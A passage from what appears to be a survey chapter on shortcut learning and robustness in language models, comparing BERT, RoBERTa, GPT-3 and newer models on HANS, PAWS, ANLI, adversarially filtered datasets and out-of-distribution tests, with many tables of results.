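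One dataset about debates, for example, includes the argument that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are meant to remove. This argument opposes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms. When an editor changed the claim to "schools should ban uniforms", the same argument supported it.

For the consistency score, each set includes the original example. If $S$ is the collection of contrast sets and $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, whose right answer is $y$, then

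$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C \in S}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in C} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

A single mistake makes the product zero for that set.

| Dataset and task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
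| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The consistency figure in the IMDb row shows that BERT almost never misclassified both reviews in a pair. It misclassified about 6 in 100 original reviews and 16 in 100 edited ones, and about 22 in 100 pairs contained at least one error. Because the edits reverse the sentiment, BERT must have given both reviews the same answer in nearly every pair with an error.

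People did almost as well on the edited examples as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3% on IMDb, and 73.0% against 76.0% on ROPES), so the edited examples were not much harder in themselves. However, Gardner and colleagues tested only one model on each dataset, so their results can't show whether RoBERTa is more robust than BERT.

### Model size and pre-training on HANS and PAWS

Tu and colleagues made that comparison on HANS and PAWS-QQP. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on MNLI or QQP, along with a BERT base model without pre-training. They trained each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four, and kept the version that did best on standard validation examples. They repeated everything with five random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The table gives average accuracy,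 with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Model | HANS | PAWS-QQP | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pre-training | 49.9 (0.2) | 40.6 (1.9) | 67.9 (0.5) | 83.0 (0.7) |
| BERT base | 62.5 (3.4) | 36.1 (0.8) | 84.5 (0.1) | 90.8 (0.3) |
| BERT large | 71.4 (0.6) | 40.1 (1.8) | 86.2 (0.2) | 91.3 (0.3) |
| RoBERTa base | 74.1 (0.9) | 42.6 (1.9) | 87.4 (0.2) | 91.5 (0.2) |
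| RoBERTa large | 77.1 (1.6) | 39.5 (4.8) | 89.1 (0.1) | 89.0 (3.1) |

The larger version of each model did better on HANS, by 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa base also beat BERT large, which has almost three times as many parameters. RoBERTa's pre-training therefore helped more on this test than the extra size did, whether because of the larger corpus or the new recipe.

PAWS-QQP shows no such pattern. Pre-training did not raise BERT base's score, and RoBERTa large did worse than RoBERTa base. All the scores are far below the 69% that a model would get by always predicting "not a paraphrase", so the differences of a few points may only reflect how often each model predicts "paraphrase".

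### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues explain both results by the number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, meaning examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In MNLI they counted 727 non-entailment examples whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise, which is less than 0.2% of the training set. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because the two teams matched words differently. Tu and colleagues propose that a model can generalize from so few counterexamples only if it is pre-trained.

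To test this, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment examples by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They removed more and more examples from the top of the list and fine-tuned the models again. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, and RoBERTa large scored slightly better. Removing the same number of random examples didn't lower scores this way, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause.

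This is good evidence that the counterexamples matter, but the removed 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, many more than the 727 clearest counterexamples. Most of the removed pairs must therefore have shared only some of their words, so the models seem to learn from partial counterexamples too.

The results for each HANS category fit the explanation. About 85% of the 727 examples contradict only the broadest rule, lexical overlap. RoBERTa base did best on lexical overlap (88.5%), followed by constituents (70.0%) and subsequences (63.9%). The order was the same for BERT base, with 75.8%, 59.1% and 52.7%.

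PAWS is harder to learn from examples than HANS. QQP contains 247 pairs with identical words and different meanings, about a third of the number of counterexamples in MNLI, and each pair also seems to help less. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models improved slowly on PAWS and had difficulty reaching 90%. HANS sentences follow a few templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences vary in structure and average 21. BERT and RoBERTa did worse on the longer and more complex PAWS sentences. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough to learn the patterns in HANS but not those in PAWS.

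Rare examples also take longer to learn. Training reduces the average error over the whole dataset, and a few hundred examples contribute very little to that average at first. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that models tend to pick up easy, unreliable features early in training. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This probably explains most of the difference between their 62.5% on HANS for BERT base and the 53.8% they quote from earlier work. Stopping training when the standard score levels off will usually produce a less robust model.

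### Does pre-training let a model extrapolate?

Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps a model generalise from rare examples but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns that are missing from its fine-tuning data. A second experiment supports this. Fine-tuning BERT base on QQP together with three inference datasets raised its PAWS-QQP score from 36.1% to 45.9%. The score fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Most of the benefit of the extra datasets therefore depended on the counterexamples, which are a tiny part of QQP.

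McCoy and colleagues' work on HANS gives a more mixed answer. They added HANS-like examples to MNLI but withheld some of the templates, then tested BERT on the withheld ones:

| Withheld template | Right answer | BERT trained on MNLI alone | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject ("The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor") | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
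| Passive ("The authors were supported by the tourists") | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

BERT handled swapped subjects and objects perfectly, although none of the added examples contained a swap. MNLI has a few similar cases, so the pattern wasn't entirely new, but BERT didn't need many examples of each construction. It failed on passives, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another. The added data still included passive sentences for which the answer was non-entailment, and BERT seems to have learned from them that passives never entail the hypothesis.

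The removal experiments also can't show that a model is unable to extrapolate. If every high-overlap example in the training data is an entailment, the shortcut and the intended task give the same answers on those examples. The fine-tuning data then doesn't determine which rule the model should learn, and a model that learns the simpler one may still be able to learn the other.

Removing the examples that support the shortcut doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that removed MNLI's high-overlap entailments and contradictions whose hypothesis contains a negation. A model trained in the ordinary way on the remaining examples scored 54.3% on HANS, where a model would score 50% by always answering "entailment" or by answering "non-entailment" whenever words overlap. Its accuracy on MNLI was only 58.9%, so it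 had also become much worse at the basic task.

The claim is therefore roughly true of BERT and RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning, since they usually follow the shortcut without counterexamples. It is too strong as a claim about pre-training in general. Prompted models such as GPT-3 are not fine-tuned on a task, so they cannot learn shortcuts that way.

### Differences between random seeds

These comparisons all assume that a model's score on a challenge set is reasonably stable. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT base on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

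| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, subsequence, non-entailment | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, constituent, non-entailment | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The runs scored almost the same on the standard test but very differently on lexical overlap, so the standard score doesn't reveal this variation. Many sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well, and small random differences determine which one training reaches.

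Single runs are therefore a poor basis for comparing models on HANS. The standard deviation on the lexical-overlap category was 12 points, so the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of about 17 points ($12\sqrt{2}$). A comparison based on one run each of BERT and RoBERTa could show a lead of that size by chance. BERT's 16% in the original HANS study by McCoy and colleagues was 12 points below the average of the 100 runs.

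Tu and colleagues' results are more reliable because they average five runs and cover all of HANS, so swings in one category affect the overall score less. For BERT base, a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs gives a standard error of about 1.5, so BERT large's 8.9-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On PAWS-QQP, RoBERTa large scored 3 points below RoBERTa base, but its results varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance.

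These studies repeated the fine-tuning but used a single pre-trained copy of each model, so they did not test how much results vary between pre-training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that repeating the pre-training would produce even larger differences.

### Other shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa

Models use shortcuts other than word overlap, and RoBERTa's advantage depends on which one a test targets. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) compares the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned on MNLI. XLNet is a 2019 model that learns to predict words in varying orders. Some of the tests add an irrelevant phrase that doesn't change the right answer, and others test knowledge of opposites and numbers.

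| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI examples | 86.0 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 61.2 | 64.3 | 71.0 |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 57.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 83.7 | 87.5 | 87.2 |
| One spelling error in the hypothesis | 79.5 | 85.3 | 83.5 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 64.6 | 63.9 | 74.7 |
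| Numerical reasoning | 56.8 | 64.9 | 63.9 |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 4 points on the original examples, but by only 2 to 3 when text was added to the hypothesis. On the test with opposites, RoBERTa did no better than BERT, and XLNet beat both by about 10 points. Aspillaga and colleagues report one score per model with no spread across seeds, so the small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

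The first addition lowers the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise, so a model that relies on overlap should start to miss entailments. BERT and XLNet mostly made that mistake, but RoBERTa mostly called neutral pairs entailments, which the overlap shortcut doesn't explain. Models with similar scores can therefore make different kinds of errors.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested directly whether models use shortcuts. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and kept ten that were statistically linked to a particular answer. They then edited examples to remove the patterns without changing the right answer. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the right answer. If a model's confidence in the linked answer fell after the edit, they concluded that it had been using the pattern. BERT base used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa base used six. The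 three that only BERT used were all cues for contradiction. Neither model relied on one of the strongest patterns, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, so a cue's presence in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it.

They also repeated the HANS test with three seeds. RoBERTa base scored 74.5%, close to Tu and colleagues' 74.1%, but BERT base scored 52.4%, about 10 points below their figure. RoBERTa's lead is therefore 22 points here and 12 in Tu and colleagues' study, almost entirely because the BERT scores differ. Training methods designed to suppress shortcuts raised BERT to 65.0% at best, still well below RoBERTa without them.

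RoBERTa was better than BERT at word order, but it did worse than BERT on a test of detecting toxic comments. The shortcut in this task is to treat any mention of certain groups of people as a sign of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments by the group mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic, then measured each model's accuracy on the subset where it did worst. BERT scored 59.0% and RoBERTa 55.7%, so RoBERTa still learned this association despite its advantage on word order.

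### Shortcuts in newer models

Newer language models usually answer from a prompt, with no fine-tuning on MNLI, but they can still exploit cues in a test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them alongside RoBERTa by deleting all the nouns from each example. People find many such examples impossible to answer, so a model that still does well must be using something else. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

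$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy after deletion} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy before deletion} - \text{chance}}.$$

A high $R$ is bad here because it means the model is answering without information it should need. RoBERTa and the seven newer models that answer directly kept 36–72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model and left fewer easy cues. The eighth newer model, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

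Size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, which trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

The models might instead have remembered MNLI from their pre-training corpora. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not", all seven models tested kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. This would be expected if the models used those words as cues. Most of the examples had only one human annotator, and the two styles also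 differed in length, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction was the same in every model.

With the text intact, the eight models scored 93–98% on the cue-free examples. They use shortcuts when these are available, but they can also answer correctly without the best-known ones.

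## Test sets built from a particular model's mistakes

Researchers who build a challenge set usually have to guess which shortcut a model uses, but they can avoid this by having people write examples until a model gets one wrong, or by removing the examples that are easy for a model from an existing dataset. Both methods produce difficult tests, but the scores depend heavily on which model the researchers used to build them. RoBERTa did worse than BERT on examples written to make RoBERTa fail, although it does better on most other tests.

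### How people wrote ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected their dataset, ANLI, from paid online workers in three rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. A writer sees a passage and a target answer, and writes a hypothesis for which that answer is right.
2. The adversary model answers at once, and the writer sees how much probability it gave to each option.
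3. If the model is right, the writer tries again with the same passage, up to a limit of 5 tries in round 1 and 10 in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the writer explains what might have fooled it.
4. Two other people label the example, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard examples that are still in dispute.
5. The confirmed mistakes supply all the test examples. The training data also includes attempts that the model got right.
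6. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and begin the next round against it.

In round 2, for example, one passage contrasted melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it "entailment". Two of the three people who checked the example chose "contradiction" and one chose "neutral".

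| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT large | Several copies of RoBERTa large | Several copies of RoBERTa large |
| Its fine-tuning data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides and others |
| Confirmed mistakes, as a share of attempts | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
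| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

FEVER is a dataset of claims paired with evidence. The system used copies of RoBERTa trained with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The writers' success rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new sources, but on Wikipedia passages it fell to 6.9%.

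### BERT and RoBERTa on ANLI

All the models below are large versions. Guessing would give about 33% on each round.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
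| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT was guaranteed to score zero on round 1 because the writers chose examples that fooled it. In rounds 2 and 3 they targeted RoBERTa instead, which put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. With the same fine-tuning data, RoBERTa beats BERT by 4 points on MNLI but scores 3.5 points lower than BERT on round 2 and 6.7 points lower on round 3.

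RoBERTa does worst on a round when its fine-tuning data match the adversary's, scoring 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. These scores are above zero because the writers only had to fool one copy of the model, and other copies got some of the same examples right. But the scores are far below chance, so RoBERTa models fine-tuned this way must share most of the mistakes.

Training on all three rounds of ANLI raises every model's score, but RoBERTa's lead over BERT still depends on which model the examples were written to fool. RoBERTa leads by 16 points on round 1, which targeted BERT, and by less than 1 point on rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa. With 1,000 to 1,200 test examples per round, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller leads could easily be due to chance. XLNet, which no round targeted, scored highest on rounds 2 and 3.

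Some of the improvement from training on ANLI may come from learning how people word each kind of hypothesis. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same data but gave it only the hypotheses, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Including the passage added 24 points on round 1 but less than 3 on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the later examples are very hard, but it also means that a model could have scored nearly as well on those rounds without the passage. Later models can also use the wording of the hypotheses. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a large version of T5 given only the hypotheses scored 52.6% on ANLI, compared with 64.2% on MNLI and 70.9% on SNLI. A fine-tuned model's ANLI score should therefore be compared with about 50% rather than the 33% expected from guessing.

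### How adversarial filtering works

AFLite, the method behind the filtered version of SNLI, starts from an existing dataset and so needs no new writing. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to build a test of common sense. A WinoGrande question asks which of two nouns fits a blank, as in "The ladder didn't fit in the van because the ___ was too long". AFLite works as follows:

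1. Fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. For WinoGrande, this meant fine-tuning RoBERTa on 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. Use the adversary model to turn each remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings, and test it on the held-out part. Repeat this with many random splits.
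4. Give each example $i$ a predictability score,

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{right held-out predictions for } i}{\text{all held-out predictions for } i}.$$

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided that the scores are above a set threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining examples. Stop when the dataset reaches its target size or too few examples are above the threshold.

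If a classifier this simple can reliably predict an example's answer, the example may contain an obvious cue. AFLite's main advantage over a hand-made challenge set is that nobody has to identify the cue first. But an example may also be predictable because it is easy, and AFLite removes those examples too.

Repeating the filtering leaves a harder set of examples. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable SNLI examples in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the rest, compared with 62.6% on the same number of examples chosen by the full procedure.

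They also filtered SNLI with weaker adversaries. ESIM is a network that predates BERT. In the table below, each column heading names the version of SNLI used to train and test the models.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa's lead | 1.3 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
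| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Filtering with a stronger adversary makes the test harder for both models and for people. RoBERTa's lead is largest when BERT is the adversary and 4 points smaller when RoBERTa is. On ANLI, RoBERTa's lead disappeared in the rounds that targeted RoBERTa. The drop is probably smaller here because AFLite's linear classifiers are much weaker than a fully fine-tuned model.

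HellaSwag, another test of common sense, uses an older form of filtering. Each question gives the start of a passage and four possible continuations, one real and three written by a language model. The filtering program trains an adversary model to spot the false continuations, replaces those it spots, and retrains the adversary. Le Bras and colleagues warn that a model might do well on a test like this by learning to tell machine-written text from human text instead of using common sense.

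### What a low score says about ability

Bowman argues that absolute scores on tests written to fool a model are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". The argument has four premises:

1. If a model makes any mistakes at all, people who search long enough can fill a test set with them.
2. The model will score 0% on that test, whether it normally gets 30% of examples wrong or 0.3%.
3. Similar models make many of the same mistakes, so they will also score badly, regardless of their ability.
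4. People often disagree about the right answer in NLI, and even a careful person will sometimes differ from the majority. The same procedure could therefore produce a test on which that person scores 0%.

ANLI's figures support the first three. In round 2, writers who were paid extra for fooling RoBERTa succeeded on 8% of their attempts, counting only confirmed mistakes. The test set consists entirely of examples from that 8%. RoBERTa handled most of the writers' attempts correctly, so its test score of 19.3% understates its accuracy across all of them. BERT's below-chance scores on the same round suggest that it shares some of RoBERTa's weaknesses.

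Disagreement between people matters less for ANLI, because other workers checked the test examples. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert annotate all 3,200 development examples, which Nie and colleagues collected in the same way as the test examples. The expert disagreed with 2–3% of the official answers and found another 3% or so ambiguous. These problems are far too rare to explain scores below 50%, but they put the highest realistic score somewhat below 100%.

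Some answers have also gone out of date. One hypothesis reads "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". This was true in 2019, because two films have that title, one from 1978 and one from 2004. The official answer is still "entailment", but a model that takes the current year to be 2026 should answer differently.

Bowman's conclusion is convincing for low scores, especially those of the adversary model and its close relatives, but less so for high scores. A model that got 95% of ANLI right would almost certainly be good at inference, unless it had seen the answers or learned the cues in the hypotheses.

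Bowman also found papers that cite ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation or struggle with numbers. ANLI can't support such general claims, because the writers kept only the cases that the model got wrong. It is better evidence of which mistakes were easiest to find. Williams and colleagues' expert judged that 41% of round 1 examples depended on numerical reasoning, compared with 20% in round 3. They suggest that training on the earlier rounds had made the model harder to fool with numbers, although the new sources in round 3 also contained fewer numbers.

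### How the adversary changes rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues tested whether filtered test sets at least rank models correctly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they used 18 pre-trained models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, both as adversaries and as models to test. They trained every model on ordinary data and used AFLite to filter only the test examples, which came from MNLI, SNLI and two datasets of common-sense questions.

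Stronger adversaries generally lowered all the models' scores. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but when the strongest version of DeBERTa was the adversary, none scored above 45%. The filtering also caused three problems:

- **Unstable rankings.** The order of the models changed with the choice of adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI.
- **A penalty for the adversary.** Nearly every model fell several places when the adversary came from the same pre-trained model, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.
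- **Disputed examples.** The stronger the adversary, the less the original annotators had agreed about the examples that remained. Comparisons between models therefore depended on the answers that people were least sure of.

The rankings changed partly because the scores were close together. With the strongest adversaries, nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few right answers could move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where most scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

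Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty on ANLI. Most of the models they fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3, but RoBERTa large scored well below chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. ANLI has only two kinds of adversary, BERT and RoBERTa, so this is weaker evidence than the filtering experiments, but it is consistent with the results of Nie and colleagues and with the AdvGLUE scores of models not used to select that benchmark's edits.

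A test set built from one model's mistakes can still rank models if none of them is closely related to that adversary and their scores are well above chance. Comparing different sizes of GPT-3 on ANLI meets the first condition, but comparing BERT with RoBERTa does not, since each was an adversary in at least one round.

### Adversarial examples as training data

The objections to using these datasets as tests don't apply to training on them, which is judged by whether a model improves on other tests. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with the same number of ANLI examples. Accuracy on the three ANLI rounds rose by 27, 17 and 15 points, and MNLI accuracy did not fall. Adding ANLI to the fine-tuning data also raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but made almost no difference on tests of distracting negation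 and word overlap.

Adding more ordinary training data is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Adding FEVER to RoBERTa's fine-tuning data changed its scores on ANLI rounds 2 and 3 by about a point or less. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), adding 600,000 training pairs from MNLI and FEVER raised ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points.

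Filtered data can also make a model less dependent on shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa large on three versions of SNLI and tested it on the HANS examples whose right answer is "non-entailment":

| HANS category | All of SNLI (550,000 examples) | Filtered (182,000) | Random subset (182,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 | 94.1 | 56.6 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 46.3 | 19.6 |
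| Constituent | 21.7 | 38.5 | 13.8 |

The filtered third of the data worked better than the whole dataset, and much better than a random third. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that models learn to avoid the overlap shortcut from rare counterexamples, since filtering makes those counterexamples a larger share of the training data. The constituent score had a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, so that gain is less certain.

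Training on adversarial examples doesn't always make a model more robust overall. Phang and colleagues cite experiments in which it improved performance on other adversarial tests but reduced performance on ordinary text from new sources. They also cite work in which many successive rounds of collecting adversarial examples gave better results.

### GPT-3 from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

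None of the GPT-3 models was used as an adversary in building ANLI, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. They were all trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. OpenAI tested them by few-shot prompting, with 50 examples in the prompt for ANLI and WinoGrande and 20 for HellaSwag.

| Parameters | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
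|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 32.1 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 51.3 |
| 350 million | 32.5 | 33.8 | 34.4 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 760 million | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.5 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 33.5 | 32.6 | 32.7 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.9 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| 175 billion | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
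| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Best fine-tuned model at the time | 73.8 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 85.6 | 84.6 |

On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, every increase in size raised GPT-3's score. On ANLI, the seven smaller models stayed close to chance, with no visible improvement from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model closed 46% of the gap between chance and the best result on round 3, but only 9% on round 1 and 4% on round 2, so the often-repeated statement that it closed almost half the gap applies only to round 3.

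The way researchers built the tests can't fully explain this contrast, because GPT-3 shows a similar pattern on RTE, an ordinary inference test. The seven smaller models scored between 47% and 61% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, and the largest scored 73%. Even the largest model scored at chance on a task that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, which would affect its ANLI scores regardless of how the examples were collected.

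HellaSwag suits GPT-3 much better than ANLI does, because choosing the most likely continuation is close to what the model learned in pre-training. The largest model scored 78.9% on HellaSwag with no examples in the prompt, almost the same as with 20. On ANLI round 3, it scored 34.5% with no examples, 35.1% with one and 40.2% with 50. The model apparently had to learn the ANLI task from the prompt, which the smaller models could not do.

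The GPT-3 series therefore shows that a larger model can do much better on filtered tests, but not that size makes a model robust to filtering. Showing that would require comparing each model's scores on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same questions.

### ANLI scores since GPT-3

Williams and colleagues wrote in 2020 that GPT-3's result on ANLI might mean the test "may require radically new ideas", but later models improved without them. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues prompted three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which learns to predict the next token as GPT-3 does, and three models from Mistral. On ANLI round 3, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, though none scored above 70%. Accuracy rose with size across the three Llama models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), which were trained on the same amount of text.

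The models may have seen parts of ANLI during pre-training, because its passages come from public sources such as Wikipedia. Madaan and colleagues found overlapping text in almost every ANLI example, which left too few clean examples for a reliable comparison. They concluded that the overlap probably did not inflate the scores.

*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tests newer open models on round 3. It reports macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three answers and averages the results. The last column gives the best score from several kinds of prompt, so it slightly overstates the models' performance.

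| Model | No examples in the prompt | Best score with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 60.0 | 66.8 |

The larger model in each family scored higher than the smaller one, by 13 to 16 points without examples and by 11 to 15 points with them. All six models are small by 2026 standards, so current models can score higher.

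Model size can't explain all of the progress since GPT-3. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models have about one fortieth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, yet they scored higher with no examples than it did with 50, although the comparison is between macro-F1 and accuracy, which differ slightly. Longer pre-training is one likely reason. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, it began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook a fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. GPT-3's training stopped at 300 billion, so its poor ANLI scores may owe as much to too little training as to the difficulty of the test, though the newer model also differed from GPT-3 in its architecture and training text.

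## Changes of source and style without an adversary

Most text that a model processes in use was not written to fool it, but some may come from unfamiliar sources. Accuracy usually drops less on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests that change only the source than it does under attack, and on some of these tests BERT and RoBERTa lose almost no accuracy. RoBERTa tends to lose less than BERT, but much of that advantage may reflect its higher standard accuracy.

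### Average and worst-case accuracy

Accuracy after an attack measures the worst case, whereas an ordinary OOD test uses one version of each example and estimates the average. The two can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose a model handles 98% of all acceptable rewordings of a text. It will score about 98% on rewordings picked at random, which suggests that ordinary users would see a mistake about 2% of the time. If its errors are independent, however, an attacker who tries 100 rewordings will find at least one mistake with probability $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$.

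Hendrycks and colleagues chose natural changes because they thought adversarial examples often had little to do with performance in real use. But researchers decide which datasets to compare, and a new dataset may be harder than the old one for people and models alike, so a lower score on it doesn't always show a weakness in the model.

### Thirteen models on seven datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues either split a dataset by source or paired two similar datasets, then trained on one part and tested on another.

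| Task | Dataset | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 and IMDb | Short reviews by film critics; long reviews by the public |
| Sentiment | Yelp | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Star rating | Amazon | Five categories of clothing; music; films |
| Sentence similarity | STS-B | Headlines; news sentences; image captions; video captions |
| Reading comprehension | ReCoRD | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
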